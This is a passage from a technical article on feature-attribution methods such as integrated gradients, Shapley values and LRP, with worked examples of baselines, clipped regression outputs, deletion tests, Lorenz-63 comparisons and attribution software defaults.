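In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for linear models in general. When the fill-in value is zero, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible score. When noise is added instead, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same kind of circularity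 in language models. Value zeroing scores features by the effect of setting them to zero, so no other method should beat it in a test that measures the same effect.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking in the deletion test changed considerably with the fill-in value. The ranking in the insertion test was more stable, but they don't consider it more reliable. An insertion test starts from an image unlike any photograph, and 80% of its score came from steps where the image was still far from the training data. They suspect methods score well on it by quickly restoring something the network recognises.

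They want a fill-in value that removes the information in a region without making the image look too strange to the network. None of the existing values they tested did both. For most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image consisted of fill-in values. They instead generate an image for which all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This did better on the two criteria combined, but every network needs its own image. A patch of this image inside a photograph also isn't necessarily neutral, because it is the whole image that produces the zero activations.

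Recent studies differ in how they deal with the problem:

- *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested explanations of a model for breast MRI scans. The same two methods came out on top in the deletion test with every replacement, but which of them was first depended on the replacement. The paper settled on attention masking as the most principled choice.
- *MambaLIFT* fixed the average colour as its main fill-in value in advance and then repeated the test with blurred pixels, leaving the attributions unchanged.
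- *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried the average of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy patients' images. The results varied, and the paper found no clear criterion for choosing among them. It gave up on such tests for its medical images, where replacing pixels easily distorts the subtle patterns that the classifier looks for.

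Retraining is another way to deal with inputs unlike the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a test called ROAR, which removes the top features from the data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. Because the new model has been trained on the fill-in values, a loss of accuracy is more likely to come from lost information. However, each point on the accuracy curve requires training another model, and none of these is the original model.

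### Deletion tests for regression

In a classifier, the tests measure the fall in the probability of the predicted class. In a regression model, the prediction may rise or fall, because replacing features with the fill-in values moves it towards the model's output for an input made entirely of those values. For example, if the question is why 2022 was cooler than 2025, replacing the important 2022 temperatures with those of 2025 should raise the prediction.

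A classifier can also be scored by how often its decision changes, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* does. A model that predicts a price can't be scored this way because its output isn't divided into classes.

*BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, therefore ranks a regression model's features by the absolute size of their attributions and measures the absolute change in the prediction. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also uses absolute changes, for graph-based models of the Earth system. In a Hurricane Laura example, it replaced inputs with their training averages and compared ordering them by integrated gradients, by the size of their values, and at random. The paper concludes that the attributions did well at capturing the inputs that drove the prediction, although they partly overlapped with the largest inputs. Some overlap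 is expected if the inputs are standardised, because a large value is then far from the average that replaces it.

Absolute changes remove the problem of direction but create another. Suppose a model values a house at 300,000 dollars and an average house at 280,000. The location contributes +60,000, the poor condition −50,000 and the garden +10,000, and the features don't interact. Here are the results of replacing them with average values in two different orders, in thousands of dollars:

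| Features replaced | Price, largest effects first | Absolute change | Price, positive effects first | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 60 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 290 | 10 | 230 | 70 |
| 3 | 280 | 20 | 280 | 20 |

The first order is location, condition, garden, which correctly ranks the features by the size of their effects. The second puts condition last, behind the much less important garden, but gets the better score. In the first order, the effects of location and condition nearly cancel, so the absolute change is small after the test removes the two most important features.

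Keeping the signs avoids this. Ancona and colleagues propose a measure called sensitivity-n, which compares the fall in the output when a random set of n features is removed with the sum of those features' attributions. For location and condition, the attributions add up to 10,000 dollars, which matches the fall in price. They drew 100 random sets for each n and computed the correlation between the two quantities. They also proved that, for the methods they studied, the attributions can match the fall in the output exactly for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

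For a regression model, the size of the errors matters as well as the correlation, because attributions that are all double their correct values would still correlate perfectly. The fill-in value must also equal the attribution's baseline. If the test replaced the house's features with zeros instead of average values, even these correct attributions would fail.

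## Cutting the output at a threshold

People also apply a threshold to a regression model's output instead of its input, because a boundary makes explanations easier to interpret. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that classifiers, unlike regression models, offer a decision boundary to compare with and class probabilities that give some idea of the model's confidence. Two common ways to give a regression model a boundary are to clip the output, so that everything below a reference output counts as zero, and to replace the quantity with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the price is above 1,000 dollars.

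### Clipping the price in an auction

In the auction example of Letzgus and colleagues, the price is the higher of two bids, $1,100 and $900. Relative to a baseline of two zero bids, their Shapley values are $650 and $450. Each value is the bid's average contribution to the price over the two orders in which the bids can be switched on. If the $1,100 bid is first, it adds $1,100 and the other bid adds nothing. If the $900 bid is first, it adds $900 and the higher bid adds $200.

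The seller only wants to explain the 100 dollars above the minimum price of 1,000. Clipping replaces the model f with

g(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

where ỹ is the reference output, here 1,000. The 900-dollar bid now adds nothing in either order, because it never lifts the price above 1,000.

| Output explained | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 650 and 450 | 1,100 and 0 |
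| Price above 1,000 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

Integrated gradients give all the credit to the higher bidder in both rows, just as they gave it to the left gloves in a pair. Someone who used only integrated gradients might conclude that the reference output affects the total but not how it is divided.

The two methods agree on some functions. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the condition that the function must be the sum of a multilinear part, in which each feature appears at most once in any product, and a smooth function of each feature separately. The higher of two bids doesn't have this form, because it has a kink where the bids are equal.

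Without clipping, the user needs a baseline with a price of 1,000 to explain the 100 dollars, and many baselines have that price. Baseline bids of 1,000 and 0 give Shapley values of 100 and 0, but baseline bids of 0 and 1,000 give 150 and −50, because the second bidder appears to have lowered their bid. Letzgus and colleagues warn that picking one such baseline can bias the explanation. Clipping lets the user keep zero bids as the baseline, since their clipped output is zero.

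### When clipping keeps the baseline usable

Clipping works only if the reference output lies between the output at the baseline and the prediction. Letzgus and colleagues write this as 0 ≤ ỹ ≤ f(x) for a baseline with an output of zero. Suppose the bids are only 800 and 700 dollars. The price is 200 dollars below the seller's minimum, but the clipped output is zero for both the baseline and the input, so neither bid gets any attribution and the shortfall is unexplained. Comparing 2022 with the warmer year 2025 would fail the same way with a map of 0 °C as the baseline and the 2025 prediction as the threshold.

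For predictions below the reference, one can use min(0, f(x) − ỹ) instead, but this requires a baseline whose output is at or above the reference, such as two bids of 1,500 dollars. A user who wants to explain both high and low prices therefore needs two baselines. Letzgus and colleagues used clipped Shapley values as the standard in their five-dataset test and left out all predictions below the reference, so the test provides no evidence about them.

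The formula above is a soft threshold, while the seller's revenue has a hard one. The seller receives 1,100 dollars if the item sells and nothing if the bids are too low. Integrated gradients would miss the jump at that threshold and account for only 100 of the 1,100 dollars.

### What clipping does to a linear model

Suppose f = a + b, the input is (6, 4), the baseline is (0, 0) and the reference output is 4. The prediction is 10, so there are 6 units to explain.

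| Method | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, no clipping | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, clipped | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Shapley values, clipped | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The output reaches 4 two fifths of the way along the line from (0, 0) to (6, 4). The clipped function has a slope of 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the average slope for both features is 0.6. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies both attributions by 0.6, which gives the right total but leaves their proportions unchanged, so the user learns nothing new about the features.

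The line crosses the reference output at (2.4, 1.6), and using this point as the baseline for the original model also gives attributions of 3.6 and 2.4. The same is true for any model whose output rises past the reference once along the line and stays above it, because clipping removes the first part of the path, which is equivalent to starting at the crossing point. In the auction, the crossing point is a pair of bids of 1,000 and 818 dollars. With integrated gradients, clipping therefore amounts to choosing a new baseline that blends the old baseline and the input, though the user may never notice.

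Shapley values do change the proportions, because clipping makes the features interact. In the original model, which has no interactions, a adds 6 whether it switches first or second. After clipping, it adds 2 if it switches first, because the first 4 units don't count, and 6 if it switches second.

Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can introduce bias, but they expect it to introduce less than picking a new baseline would. Whether the attributions of 4 and 2 are biased depends on what they are meant to explain. Feature a would exceed the reference on its own and b would only just reach it, which is a reason to give a a larger share of the credit for exceeding it. The original 6 to 4 split better describes how the model adds up its inputs, but a method that kept those proportions would be marked wrong if it were evaluated against clipped Shapley values.

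### Turning the quantity into a yes-or-no question

Instead of clipping the price, one could train a classifier to predict whether it is above 1,000 dollars, and explain the classifier. Letzgus and colleagues object that many functions have the same decision boundary. They give three examples for the price P:

| Score | At P = 1,000 | At P = 1,100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
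| P² / 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,210 | 210 |
| tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 |

Tanh levels off at 1, so the third score never exceeds 1,001. All three scores exceed 1,000 in exactly the same auctions, so a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels could learn any of them. Attributions relative to the boundary would then add up to 100, 210 or 1, and only the first is the amount in dollars. This is why the paper advises developers to predict the original quantity if its unit matters to the user.

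Applying the threshold to an accurate regression model avoids this ambiguity but still loses information. Suppose the lower bid is 1,050 dollars, and the higher bid is 1,100 in one auction and 5,000 in another. Either bid alone would put the price above 1,000, so each bid gets a Shapley value of 1/2 for the yes-or-no answer in both auctions. For the clipped price, the higher bid gets 75 dollars in the first auction and 3,975 in the second, while the lower bid gets 25 in both. Integrated gradients again miss the jump in the yes-or-no answer and give both bids zero.

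Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for a model that adds up two independent features and answers "yes" if the score is at least zero. They compared Shapley values for the score with those for the decision, averaging over the data instead of using a single baseline. Suppose the features have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. For a case with values of 1 and about −1, which puts the score almost exactly at the cutoff, their formulas give:

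| Output explained | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −1 |
| Decision, score just above the cutoff | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Decision, score just below the cutoff | 0.02 | −0.52 |

A tiny change in either feature flips the decision and changes which feature looks most important, while the attributions of the score hardly change. This could confuse two applicants with nearly identical data.

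A feature with an average value can also receive credit for the decision. If we add 1 to the score, a case with average values for both features has score attributions of 0 and 0, but decision attributions of 0.24 and 0.09. Learning that a feature is average rules out the very low values that could have led to a "no", so it makes a "yes" more certain.

### When the decision is what needs explaining

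Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue for explaining the decision rather than the predicted risk. A customer who is refused a loan wants to know why, and attributions of the predicted risk may mislead them. Suppose a system rejects applications with a risk score above 50, and two features each add 60 points to a score that starts at 0. Both features get a large attribution, but removing either one leaves a score of 60, so the application is still rejected.

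One proposed explanation of a decision is a set of inputs that reverses it when all of them are changed, but not when any is left out. In the original auction, removing the 1,100-dollar bid prevents the sale and removing the 900-dollar bid doesn't, so the explanation is the higher bid alone. If the bids are 1,100 and 1,050 dollars, both must be removed to prevent the sale. The seller learns why the item sold, but not how much each bidder added to the price.

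The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of threshold. Letzgus and colleagues object to adding a threshold to a regression model so that tools for classifiers can be used on it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues discuss a threshold that a system uses to make decisions, and they point out that it may not belong to any single model. For example, a shop might multiply one model's predicted probability that a customer will buy by another model's predicted purchase size, and send an offer if the result is high enough, in which case explaining either model separately would not explain why the customer got the offer.

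The method that Löfström and colleagues (2025) present in *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* answers threshold questions with the regression model, without a separate classifier, and lets the user choose the threshold afterwards. In an example from the Calibrated Explanations documentation, the user asks for the probability that a house costs at most 5 million. According to *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), the method builds a distribution of likely outcomes around the prediction, finds the percentile at which the threshold lies, and then calibrates this probability. It gives each feature a weight with an uncertainty interval.

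Unlike clipping, this accounts for how uncertain the prediction is. A predicted price of 1,010 dollars is weak evidence of a price above 1,000 if the model is typically off by 100. But far from the threshold, the probability flattens out as any classifier's does, so predictions of 2,000 and 5,000 dollars may both give nearly 100%. The calibration also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and it has no documented guarantee if the data drift.

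### Age estimates from faces

Developers often turn age estimation into classification by sorting faces into age groups. Letzgus and colleagues compared the two approaches in their face-age experiment. Their regression network consisted of VGG-16, an image network pretrained on everyday photographs, followed by a layer of 256 ReLU units and a linear output. They restructured its last layers to explain its predictions relative to ages 10, 40 and 80. For classification, they trained a second network with a sigmoid output to decide whether a person was over or under 50.

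The classifier produced one heatmap per face, while the regression model produced three. Relative to age 40, the 50-year-old's face had no strongly positive or negative areas, which the researchers interpret to mean that it had no features unusual for that age group. Relative to age 10, the 1-year-old's low estimate came mainly from the area around the eyes. The researchers conclude that the classifier's heatmaps could not show such details.

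The comparison relies on a visual reading of three faces, and it is uneven because the classifier had only one threshold. Classifiers for ages 10, 40 and 80 would also have produced three heatmaps per face, although each would have needed its own training. A 50-year-old is probably close to the classifier's boundary, where there is little evidence to show for either side.

The explanations of age estimates for people younger than the reference age have another weakness. The usual restructuring formula didn't suit these cases, so the team changed it to raise the activations of units that increase the estimated age and lower those of units that decrease it. The first adjustment is a quarter the size of the second. The 1-year-old's hat may grow more important at higher reference ages partly because of that choice.

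### Dividing the output into ranges

*XpertAI*, the later method by Letzgus and colleagues, clips the output several times instead of once. With slices of width τ, the amount in slice m, counting from 0, is

zₘ = min(max(f(x) − mτ, 0), τ)

If the output is positive, the slices add up to the prediction. For f = a + b at (6, 4) with τ = 4, the prediction is 10 and the slices are 4, 4 and 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can explain each slice directly, but LRP needs the specially trained layer described earlier.

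The user then asks a question by giving each slice a weight. To ask why a prediction is 60 instead of 50, the user can give the slice from 50 to 60 a weight of 1 and the others 0, which is the same as clipping at 50. The paper also suggests smoother weights centred on the reference. These also count part of the output below 50, so the attributions no longer have to add up to the 10-unit difference. If the attribution method is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of outputs gets the same weighted sum of attributions, one can explain all the slices in advance and answer new questions immediately.

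Slicing is useful only if the model behaves differently in different ranges. In the linear example, integrated gradients divide every slice 60:40. The split does differ between slices in the paper's wine model, which predicts the average ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines with an R² of around 0.7. For the wines with the highest predicted ratings, ordinary integrated gradients made price by far the most important feature. With three slices, price dominated only the lowest one and contributed almost nothing to the highest, where the other quality criteria mattered much more.

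Letzgus and colleagues interpret the top slice as what distinguishes an excellent wine from a good one. But with integrated gradients, a slice is a part of the path between the baseline and the wine being explained. The "good wine" is therefore a numerical blend of that wine and the baseline, and may not resemble any wine that anyone has rated. An average over real wines with good ratings would suit this comparison better.

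They also tested slices on handwritten 4s, 5s and 6s, placed on a scale from 0 to 1 so that each digit took up part of the range and its position there reflected its rotation. For 5s and 6s, the matching slice brought out the rotation, which the ordinary explanation had obscured. For 4s, nothing changed, because their slice starts at zero anyway. On the paper's quality score, where higher is better, the gains were much larger for LRP than for integrated gradients:

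| Number of slices | LRP, ordinary | LRP, sliced | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the normalisation changes with the number of slices. Using more slices also means fewer training examples in each. The paper leaves choosing the number automatically to future work.

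The method also allowed a better test of the age estimates. Letzgus and colleagues averaged LRP heatmaps over everyone with a predicted age above 77, using slices of 38.5 years. In the top slice, the eyes still counted towards old age, but the area around the mouth counted against it, which the ordinary heatmap had hidden. The team then replaced each region with its counterpart from the average face, which was younger. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the estimated age, while replacing the mouth raised it for many people, as the top slice had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than three heatmaps read by eye, although a patch from an average face can look artificial, which may have affected the estimates.

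## Checking an attribution and reporting its baseline

Attribution software returns a score for every feature even if the baseline is unsuitable or the calculation is inaccurate. Four checks catch many of these problems:

1. Compute the model's output at the baseline and ask whether it is the intended comparison.
2. Test whether the attributions add up to the change in output.
3. Repeat the calculation with other baselines that would also suit the question.
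4. Compare attribution methods, using the same baseline for each.

### The output at the baseline

The first check is to run the model on the baseline, usually just once. A regression model's output should match the reference the user has in mind, such as last week's river flow. Checking that a classifier's baseline is neutral requires the probabilities of all the classes. If the output doesn't match the intended reference, the attributions explain a different change from the one the user asked about, even though they can still sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

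The model has to process the baseline exactly as it does during the attribution. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's uncertainty about its answers to medical questions, using other questions as baselines. The question and its baseline need the same number of tokens, so the software shortens long baselines and pads short ones. It also keeps the original question's settings for which positions the model reads. The model may be more or less uncertain about this altered baseline than about the same question in its normal form. The attributions can then correctly account for a difference that nobody meant to explain, so the team measures both outputs.

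### Completeness

The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a widely used software library, includes some small examples of the second check. One uses the function max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)), which equals 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the input (5, 2). With 100 steps, the attributions are 3.343 and −1.337, which add up to 2.006. The exact values are 3.333 and −1.333, so both attributions are about 0.3% too large in magnitude.

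If the model's slopes change continuously, adding steps removes the gap. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap then equals the error in the numerical integral. If the output jumps somewhere along the line, as with a hard threshold, a gap remains.

The theorem applies only to the sum of the attributions, so errors in individual scores can cancel and go unnoticed. For f = a² − b² with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Five evenly spaced steps give 1.2 and −1.2, which are each a fifth too large in magnitude but still add up to the correct total of 0. Repeating the calculation with many more steps and comparing the individual scores can reveal such errors. In an example by Sarpong and Commey, a user checks 200 steps against 2,000.

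*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested this on an image classifier, dividing its output among 16,384 paths through the network. With eight steps, the total was already within 1% of the change in output, but the lists of the most important paths took more steps to stabilize. For the vast majority of images, the lists at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512 steps. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee accurate amounts either, as Achara and colleagues show with constructed examples.

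### A log for a regression model

Suppose the delivery company now charges more per kilometre for heavy parcels and adds a surcharge of 15 dollars above 20 kilograms:

f = 10 + 2a + b + ab/10, plus 15 if a is above 20

A 25-kilogram parcel going 10 kilometres costs 110 dollars. The user wants to compare it with the average parcel, which weighs 5 kilograms and goes 2 kilometres. The model charges 23 dollars for that parcel, so there are 87 dollars to explain. Here are the results, in dollars:

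| Method and baseline | Weight | Distance | Sum | Change in charge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (5, 2), 10 steps | 52.80 | 20.80 | 73.60 | 87 | 13.40 |
| Integrated gradients from (5, 2), 100 steps | 52.08 | 20.08 | 72.16 | 87 | 14.84 |
| Integrated gradients from (5, 2), 1,000 steps | 52.01 | 20.01 | 72.02 | 87 | 14.98 |
| Shapley values from (5, 2) | 67 | 20 | 87 | 87 | 0 |
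| Shapley values from (15, 5) | 42.50 | 15 | 57.50 | 57.50 | 0 |

With more steps, the gap grows towards 15 dollars, the surcharge that integrated gradients miss. With ten steps, the scores were 1.60 dollars too high in total, which offset part of the missing surcharge. A smaller gap therefore doesn't always mean a better calculation. Shapley values include the surcharge and attribute it to weight.

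The last row uses the average business parcel as the baseline, which is also a sensible comparison. Weight still accounts for about three quarters of the difference, but its contribution falls from 67 to 42.50 dollars. The user can conclude from either baseline that weight is the main reason for the high charge, but the 67-dollar figure is correct only relative to the average parcel.

The baseline (5, 2) would fail the first check if the user wanted a comparison with an average charge of, say, 26 dollars, because the average parcel costs 23 dollars.

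### A log for a classifier

Suppose a two-class model has the logit

f = 2a + b² − 3

At the input (2, 2) the logit is 5, a probability of 99.3%. The integrated gradients below use 50 evenly spaced steps:

| Method and baseline | Probability at baseline | a | b | Sum | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 4.7% | 4 | 4.08 | 8.08 | 8 |
| Input-times-gradient | 4.7% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
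| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 3.02 | 5.02 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1.5, 0) | 50% | 1 | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (−0.5, 2) | 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the user wants a neutral baseline, the zero input fails the first check, because the model gives the other class a probability of 95%. Using more steps shrinks the small gaps for integrated gradients, but it cannot reduce the gap of 4 for input-times-gradient.

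The three neutral baselines give different answers about which feature matters more. Two give b the larger attribution, but the third gives b zero because b has the same value in the baseline and the input. If a can't be negative in real data, that is a good reason to exclude the third baseline. It is best to decide this before looking at the attributions, since it is easy to find reasons to reject a baseline that gives an unwelcome answer. Even realistic baselines can give different answers for single cases, as they did on the top feature for digits and house prices.

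The table also shows why methods should be compared using the same baseline. Input-times-gradient gives 4 and 8, while integrated gradients from (1, 1) give 2 and 3.02, so the methods seem to disagree about both features. When both use the zero baseline, they agree on a, and only the score for b depends on the method. The same issue can arise in *GNN-VIEW*, the tool for Earth-system models, which offers input-times-gradient for a quick overview and integrated gradients for more accurate scores. The two are comparable only if integrated gradients start from the all-zero input that input-times-gradient uses.

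Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating disagreements between two attribution methods. The investigator first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide it among the same features, then compares their baselines and ways of removing features, and measures each method's numerical error against a more accurate run. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as real. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but methods that compute different quantities need not agree.

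### What the checks can't show

Attributions can pass all four checks and still be useless. For example, the climate attributions relative to 0 °C add up exactly, but hardly anyone wants a comparison with 0 °C. Checking the arithmetic also doesn't show whether the model has learned the right relation. If a model relies on a misleading shortcut, correct attributions will credit the shortcut.

Another test is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and recompute the attributions. If the scores hardly change, they carry little information about what the model learned. But a model that learned something wrong can also pass this test, so checking whether it learned the right relation requires knowing that relation from another source.

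### A forecasting model with known equations

In August 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compared attributions with known physics, using the Lorenz-63 system. Edward Lorenz derived its three equations in 1963 from a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) circles around the two lobes of a butterfly-shaped figure, switching between them irregularly. Small changes to a starting point within a lobe usually make little difference to the forecast, but in the corridor between the lobes, a small change in x or y can send the state to the other lobe.

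The researchers simulated 200,000 steps of 0.01 time units each and trained a neural network with three hidden layers (128, 64 and 64 ReLU units) to forecast the state 25 steps ahead. The network explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data. They then applied seven methods to states from a separate simulation: the plain gradient, input-times-gradient, three LRP rules, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. The last two used the mean state as the baseline.

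For the references, the researchers used the equations to calculate how a small change in each starting value would change each forecast value. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives nine slopes for every state. They combined these slopes in three ways, each following the formula of a different family of methods:

| Reference | Matching methods |
|---|---|
| Slope at the current state | Plain gradient |
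| Slope at the current state times the current value | Input-times-gradient and LRP, with a built-in baseline |
| Average slope on the line from the baseline, times the distance | Integrated gradients and Shapley values, with a chosen baseline |

None of the references uses the trained network. The researchers compared them with the methods' scores at 500 states, using four measures:

- Sign agreement is how often the score has the same sign as the reference, leaving out the quarter of reference values closest to zero.
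- Dominant-variable accuracy is how often both give the largest value to the same input. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the three inputs for each output.
- Magnitude correlation compares the sizes of all the scores with the sizes of the reference values.

Each family matched its own reference best. For the two attribution families, sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 with the other family's. Magnitude correlation differed much more, at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. The 0.86 to 0.99 range excludes LRP's α1β0 rule, which fitted its family poorly.

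The paper's explanation for the fairly high sign agreement between families, that the equations fix the sign of each slope, is incomplete. The slope of dy/dt with respect to x is 28 − z, which changes sign when z passes 28. Multiplying a slope by a negative x or y also reverses its sign.

These results show that the method families compute different things, but they don't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the families also differ in where they measure the slope. Another comparison in the paper changed only the baseline, keeping the network and method the same. With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the two lobes roughly similar scores. With an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe as the baseline, scores were almost zero near that state and rose towards the right lobe. When the researchers computed Shapley values using real states close to the input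 as baselines, the pattern resembled the plain gradient, because both then described the effect of small changes.

### Good forecasts and wrong slopes

The researchers also looked at where the attributions departed from the physics. For each state, they measured how unevenly the equations stretch small changes by dividing the largest stretch by the smallest. This ratio tends to be high in the corridor between the lobes.

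For six of the seven methods, the distance from the matching reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error rose with the ratio (correlation 0.23). The attributions therefore tended to be furthest from the physics inside the lobes, where forecasting was easiest.

The proposed explanation is that errors grow slowly inside the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. In the corridor, it can forecast well only if its slopes capture the direction in which small changes grow fastest. This makes sense, and it means that an attribution that matches poorly may still accurately describe a network that learned the wrong slopes.

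However, the evidence linking good forecasts to poor explanations is indirect. Forecast error and explanation quality are each correlated with a third quantity, and the correlation with forecast error is weak. The distance measure may also contribute to the pattern, because it compares the overall direction of the nine values, which is probably easier to match when one direction of change dominates. The study shows that explanations can be worst where forecasts are best, but not that they generally are.

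### From three variables to a weather model

The paper calls Lorenz-63 a best case. Its equations are known exactly, its states can be plotted in three dimensions, and exact Shapley values take little compute. A weather model has a huge number of inputs, many of them strongly correlated. The equations of conventional weather models are themselves approximations, so slopes derived from them are useful for comparison but not exact.

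The correlations may therefore not carry over to larger models. The mathematical differences between the families will still hold, because they follow from the formulas. The warning about forecast accuracy will also hold, since a single counterexample shows that accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct slopes.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also reviews comparisons between large AI weather models and conventional ones. For the storm Xynthia, both kinds of model were most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. In another comparison, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold, even though its gradients were numerically exact, which is a more realistic example of correct calculations exposing a wrong relation. Both comparisons used plain gradients, so they don't test any baseline. Nobody has yet tested whether the explanations of operational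 weather models are also worst where the forecasts are best.

### What software does without a baseline

Much attribution software runs even if the user doesn't specify a baseline. The integrated gradients implementations in Captum, Seldon and DEEL all default to an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. Captum returns the completeness error only if the user asks for it. Seldon warns that a black baseline would be misleading for a classifier that distinguishes night from day, because dark pixels would get no attribution.

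In SHAP, the baseline distribution is called background data. For ensembles of decision trees, SHAP can work without it by using the number of training examples that went down each branch, which the trees store. If the user supplies background data, SHAP instead replaces the missing features with values from that data. Supplying it therefore changes both the baseline and how SHAP treats related features. For neural networks, SHAP requires background data, and the recommended amount is 100 to 1,000 random examples.

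By default, SHAP's standard tool for tabular background data keeps at most 100 rows, even if the user supplies a larger dataset. If a model's predicted house prices have a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars, the average for 100 random houses will typically differ from the full dataset's average by about 5,000 dollars. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the software logs an informational message when it reduces the data, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Python doesn't display such messages by default.

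The scale of the output can also vary between models under the same settings. By default, SHAP explains the logit of a two-class XGBoost model but the probabilities of a scikit-learn random forest. Both SHAP tools check that the attributions add up, but a user who compares the total with the wrong output will think the check has failed.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions, which they do not present as an agreed standard. Three items describe the question: the model and the explained output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it removes features, its path or sampling, the axioms it satisfies, and its numerical error and random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a test with randomised weights or data, a measure of accuracy or stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

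The list doesn't explicitly include the output at the baseline, and the two accompanying examples omit it. One explains an image classifier with a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline. Without the class probabilities for the blurred copy, a reader can't tell whether it is neutral. The other explains a credit-risk model using 1,000 reference cases from the training data but doesn't give their average risk. It also reports no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 cases, but another random sample would give somewhat different attributions.

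A report should therefore include the baseline's output, along with any scaling of the data and any thresholds. The two worked examples could be reported like this:

| Item | Delivery charge | Two-class model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained output and scale | Charge in dollars, 110 | Logit, 5 (probability 99.3%) |
| Baseline | Average parcel, 5 kg and 2 km | Hand-picked neutral point, (1, 1) |
| Output at baseline | 23 dollars | Logit 0 (probability 50%) |
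| Preprocessing | None, original units | None |
| Thresholds | Surcharge above 20 kg, inside the model | None |
| Method and path | Exact Shapley values, both orders | Integrated gradients, straight line, 50 steps |
| Attributions | Weight 67, distance 20 | a 2, b 3.02 |
| Completeness error | 0 | 0.02, or 0.4% of the change |

If the baseline is a distribution, readers also need to know how many cases it contains, how the researchers selected and weighted them, and the average and spread of the model's outputs for those cases. If the display hides small scores or drops the signs, the report should say so. In the Lorenz-63 study, adding absolute scores across the three outputs hid that y mattered mainly for the forecast of z.
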